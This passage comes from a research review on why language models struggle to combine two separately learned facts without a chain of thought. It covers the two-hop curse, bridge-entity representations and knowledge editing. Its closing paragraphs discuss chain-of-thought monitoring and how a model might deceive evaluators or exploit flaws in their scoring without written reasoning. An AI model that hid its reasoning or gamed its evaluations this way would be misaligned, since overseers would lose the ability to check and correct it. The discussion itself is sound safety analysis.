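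Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o this way. All four learned the individual facts and answered most of the test questions correctly with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy was no better than chance. Their success with a chain of thought rules out the possibility that the models had only memorised particular sentences.

A model with zero accuracy could still have made some progress, since it might raise the probability of "Showing" without making it the top answer. To check for this, the researchers compared the model's loss, which is lower when the correct answer has a higher probability, with the loss after shuffling the answers among the test questions. In the two open models, the two losses were almost the same throughout training, so the models had learned practically nothing about which city went with which person.

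One experiment tested whether facts fail to combine because models store the second fact in layers that are too early. If so, staged training that puts the first facts in lower layers and the second facts in higher ones should help. It lowered the loss only slightly, and accuracy stayed near chance. This is some evidence that the order of storage isn't the whole problem, though the training also damaged the models' recall of single facts.

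Another attempt rewarded the model for representing the bridge during two-hop questions. One version rewarded a state from which the logit lens could read the bridge's name. The other rewarded a state similar to the name's input embedding, the vector that a token starts with before the first layer. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment can't show whether a good bridge representation would have helped.

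### Facts that appear together, and facts the model already knows

The results depended heavily on where the two facts came from:

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without a chain of thought |
| --- | --- |
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented, second known from pretraining | About 20% |

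The same-document result is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning because, if "Russ" and "Showing" appear in one document, the model can learn to predict one from the other. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this happened. Adding irrelevant sentences about Russ and Hay between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten couples reduced it to chance, though the loss remained better than chance.

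With both facts in the prompt, the model answered some questions without any fine-tuning, even with ten other chains in the prompt.

The last row is the most informative. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts that involve real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, which the model could answer only if it already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of about 20 facts, the model recalled the new facts over 99% of the time and the real ones about 65%. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

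Some of that 20% may come from guessing. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) used 18 such sets and also tested the models before they learned anything about the invented people. Llama 3 8B already answered 8% of the two-hop questions correctly, and fine-tuning raised this to 17%. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 9% to only 11%. Llama's improvement probably reflects some latent two-hop reasoning, but the ability is weak, and Qwen barely had it.

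### From a curse to a narrower claim

Balesni and colleagues named this failure the two-hop curse in the first version of their paper, from November 2024. The name follows the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" often can't answer questions that go from B to A. They conjectured that language models lacked a general ability to combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. As support, they cited tests on real facts in which models scored zero in more than half of the question categories.

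The experiment with one real fact doesn't fit that conjecture, because those facts also came from separate documents. The revised version, from November 2025, keeps the original negative result but concludes that models can combine separately learned facts if they learned one of them in pretraining. It also warns that both apparent failures and apparent successes can be artifacts of the test.

Even the revised claim is a little broader than the evidence, because the invented fact always came first in these experiments and the real one second. Ye and colleagues' small transformers eventually learned to use an isolated fact as the first step but never as the second, so the order may matter here. A real fact about Scala has probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, including some where the text described the language without naming it.

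### A form for saying and a form for looking up

Balesni and colleagues explain the failure by pointing out that the model uses the bridge entity in two ways. When it learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to output "Hay". When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it receives "Hay" as input and uses it to look up a city. To answer a latent two-hop question, the model must use the result of the first lookup as the input to the second, but a hidden state that leads it to output "Hay" may be poorly suited to retrieving facts about Hay.

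A chain of thought would solve this, because once the model writes "Hay", the name becomes an ordinary input word. The hypothesis also makes predictions that researchers can test inside the model:

- After fine-tuning on a new first fact, the hidden state at the end of "Russ's spouse" should differ from the state the model has when it reads "Hay".
- Replacing the first state with the second should restore the answer, while a state for some other person shouldn't.
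- Training the model to produce the second kind of state should help more than training it to produce a state suited to saying the name.

The simplest form of the hypothesis doesn't easily explain the Scala result. The model learned to output "Scala" just as it learned to output "Hay", so it should have failed with Scala too. Perhaps a familiar entity has a representation that partly serves both purposes, but the researchers do not explain the result.

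### Replacing the bridge

Shi tested the hypothesis by editing facts in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One edit changed gelato's country of origin to Portugal. The test question asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, which should now be Lisbon. All 213 questions of this type rely first on the edited fact and then on a fact that Shi left unchanged. The models could recall 86% to 91% of these second facts before the edit.

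After fine-tuning, the models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time but answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions using their original facts. Qwen 2.5 still answered "Rome" to the question about gelato. After an edit placed the band the Fireballs in England, it answered "England" when asked for the head of state of the band's country.

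Shi obtained the state that the hypothesis calls for by running the unedited model on a neutral sentence such as "This is about Portugal" and saving the hidden state at "Portugal". Copying this state into the bridge position raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model and training method. Copying in a state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. The second hop therefore still works after fine-tuning if it gets the right input.

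This supports the second prediction, but it doesn't show that the bridge was in the wrong form. In Qwen 2.5, the state at the bridge position was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions after fine-tuning, up from 23% before. The model often seemed to still represent Italy, the old entity, rather than Portugal, the new one, in a form suited to outputting its name. So fine-tuning may have changed what the model outputs at the end of a direct question without much changing what it represents in the middle of a longer one.

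The same ambiguity affects Shi's test of 1,302 facts that Qwen 2.5 already knew about who wrote a work. At the end of "[title] was written by", the logit lens ranked the author's name among the top ten tokens 78% of the time. At the bridge position in "The person who wrote [title] died in", it did so at most 0.1% of the time in any layer from 8 to 26.

Shi takes this to mean that the model stores the author as an answer to say. But we should expect a difference, because the direct question, unlike the longer one, requires the author's name as the next word. The logit lens also misses representations that other tools, such as Patchscopes, can find. The 0.1% therefore shows only that the author isn't in a form ready to be said at that position, and the model may still represent the author there in another form.

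When Shi replaced the bridge state at layer 8 with the state for the author's name, accuracy on 758 of these two-hop questions rose from 27% to 39%. So the bridge representation was part of the problem even for facts from pretraining. Most of the answers were still wrong, in some cases perhaps because the model didn't know where the author died.

### Rewriting a fact

Shi's remedy, called LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce the right bridge state by itself:

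1. Write a few descriptions of the bridge, such as "the country of origin of gelato".
2. Run the unedited model on "This is about Portugal" and save its state at "Portugal" in a chosen layer.
3. Fine-tune the model on the new fact as usual, while also pulling its state at the end of each description towards the saved one.
4. For three other subjects of the same relation, such as other foods, keep the corresponding states where they were.

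The extra loss in the third step is:

L_read = ‖h(d) − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here d is a description, h(d) is the edited model's state at the end of d, and e is the saved state for "Portugal". The fourth step has a similar loss, L_keep. The total loss is L_text + 3(L_read + L_keep), where L_text is the ordinary training loss. Shi chose the layer where the second hop finishes reading the bridge, which was layer 24 of 28 in Qwen 2.5. The training includes no two-hop questions.

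The table shows accuracy on the 213 questions. CaKE is an editing method that adds practice questions written by another language model.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original facts, no editing | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

LEGIBLE also raised Llama's accuracy on the questions about invented people and real things to 49%, compared with 17% for ordinary fine-tuning and a ceiling of 67% when the question named the bridge.

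To test the two forms directly, Shi changed only the target state. Pulling the bridge's state towards the vector that makes the model say the bridge's name gave 22% to 23%, worse than ordinary fine-tuning, as the hypothesis predicts. However, that vector is taken directly from the output matrix and probably looks nothing like a normal state at layer 24, so it could have failed just because it is unnatural.

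Shi also tried a natural state as the target, taken when the model was about to copy a name it had just read. The model outputs the name almost every time from this state, yet using it as the target gave 49% to 67%, nearly as good as LEGIBLE. A state that is ready for output can therefore still support a lookup. Success seems to depend on whether the state carries the information the model has after reading the name. The bare input embedding, which lacks that information, gave only 25% to 27%.

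This changes the original hypothesis quite a lot. The useful distinction is whether a state contains a developed representation of the entity, regardless of whether it also helps the model output the entity's name.

### Why the repair stays with one fact

LEGIBLE also helped with facts the model already knew. Shi took the original first facts behind the 213 questions and trained Qwen 2.5 on them again, which added no new information. The test questions used second relations and descriptions that hadn't appeared in training, and the model could answer both hops separately. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89% with LEGIBLE and fell to 57% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences. (These figures are higher than the 27% and 39% above because the questions, prompts and scoring were different.)

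After Shi rewrote 120 facts of one relation, accuracy on other facts of that relation rose only from 54% to 56%. The training partly explains why the benefit didn't spread. It pulls the description of one song, book or food towards one particular state, which doesn't require the model to learn a general way of turning descriptions into entities. If the experiment kept the usual loss for other subjects, it also trained the model to keep its outputs for those subjects unchanged.

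Shi also looked for a general conversion outside the model by fitting a linear map from bridge states to the states for authors' names. For authors left out of the fitting, accuracy was 23% to 27%, no better than with no intervention. The map should have worked if every bridge were present in the wrong format and the two formats differed by a fixed linear change. Either the relation between the formats is more complicated, or the bridge state often doesn't contain enough information about the author.

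### The right information in the wrong layers

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) propose that fine-tuning stores new facts in layers that the model's reasoning doesn't use. They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on biomedical and academic facts that were mostly new to the models. The models then recalled at least 97% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of questions that chained two of them.

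To test their explanation, Dai and colleagues ran each question twice and copied the state at the head entity from one layer of the first run into a different layer of the second. This is close to the back-patching that Biran and colleagues used. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. The patch uses only the model's own state from the same question, so the model must already have had the necessary information, unless the intervention was lucky. Dai and colleagues report that the gains were much larger than those from generic disturbances.

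Dai and colleagues developed a training method that pulls a middle layer's state at the head entity towards a later layer's state. It nearly doubled one Qwen model's accuracy on chained questions. But when Shi tried it on the edited facts, it scored 11% to 25%, below ordinary fine-tuning. The tasks differ, since both facts in Dai and colleagues' chains are new. Still, a late state for "gelato" may represent "Portugal" mainly in a form suited to outputting the word, and copying that state to a lower layer wouldn't necessarily help the model find Lisbon.

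The two explanations overlap more than they conflict. A hidden state changes from layer to layer, so moving it to a different layer changes both where the information is and how well its form matches what the next layers can use. Dai and colleagues' patches show that existing information can help when it arrives at an earlier layer, while Shi's patches show that the name's own representation can help when it replaces the bridge's.

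### Exposure during pretraining

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) studied what the training text must contain for a model to combine facts. They invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a university, a friend and an enemy, and trained small models from scratch on everyone's biographies. For half the people, the training text also combined facts, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The other half, the held-out group, appeared only in text about single facts.

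They then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three-quarters of the first group and tested them on everyone else. Without combined text, a model with 97% accuracy on single facts got about 1% of the two-hop questions right. With the best of nine kinds of extra text, accuracy reached 76% for the remaining people in the first group. Accuracy never passed 2% for the held-out group.

Surprisingly, accuracy depended on whether the sentences named the bridge. Sentences that left it out, like the one about Marcus, raised accuracy to 54% when used alone. Sentences that named it, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", left accuracy at 2%. This is a reason to be suspicious of the 76%, because a sentence that links Marcus's friend directly to Ashford states the answer to the two-hop question, and the model could memorise it without using Delia.

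In the condition where the model scored 76%, its accuracy was only 60% on questions where it also answered both single-fact questions correctly. Knowing both facts should have helped if the model were combining them, so this result also suggests that it wasn't. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the extra text teaches associations about particular people rather than a reusable method.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that latent two-hop reasoning requires exposure to combined text. That may be true of their models, but it is too strong as a general rule. Llama 3 answered some questions about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen without ever seeing her in combined text, and LEGIBLE got much better results without any such text. In those cases, however, the bridge was a real entity, such as Scala, that the model knew from pretraining. Latent two-hop reasoning may therefore depend on exposure to the bridge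 and the second fact, not to the person in the question. Karmim and colleagues can't separate these effects, because they also held out everyone linked to a held-out person.

### What this means for editing facts

If a two-hop answer doesn't change after an edit, that is weak evidence that the model skipped the intermediate step. The model may have used a shortcut, such as a direct link from gelato to Rome, but Shi's results show that it may also go through the country as it should and still represent Italy at that point.

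An average score can hide a model's failure to combine facts. In the standard set of 300 edits for Qwen 2.5, 241 questions end in the new fact, so the correct answer is the word that fine-tuning taught the model to say. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 71% on the whole set but only 30% on Shi's 213 questions, where the new word is the bridge between the two facts.

The high scores on questions that end in the new word may not reflect much reasoning either. Fine-tuning made Qwen 2.5 get wrong 58% of the questions about other subjects of the same relation that it had previously answered correctly, and a model that outputs "Portugal" too readily will sometimes be right by accident. AlphaEdit, a more precise method that changes the MLPs in early layers, preserved at least 93% of the correct answers about other subjects. But it got only 6% to 12% of questions right when the edited fact came second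 and the question didn't name that fact's subject.

The difficulty persists in a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, which scored 38% on the 213 questions after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 61% using its original facts. Developers who need an edit to carry over should test it on questions where the new information is an intermediate step, and expect to repair each fact separately.

### Whether models need to write their reasoning down

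The first version of the two-hop curse paper suggested that weak latent reasoning could help with oversight, since a model would have to write its plans in its chain of thought. Every model that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned did need written reasoning to combine two newly learned facts. But this need came from how the models had learned the facts, and Shi removed much of it in a related setting by changing the training, not the architecture.

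The revised paper also cautions that the result may not apply to dangerous behaviour. To deceive its evaluators or exploit a flaw in their scoring, a model could often use facts that are in its prompt or that it learned very well in pretraining. In those cases it wouldn't need to combine two obscure facts from separate documents, and the models could already do some two-hop reasoning without writing it down when the facts were in the prompt.
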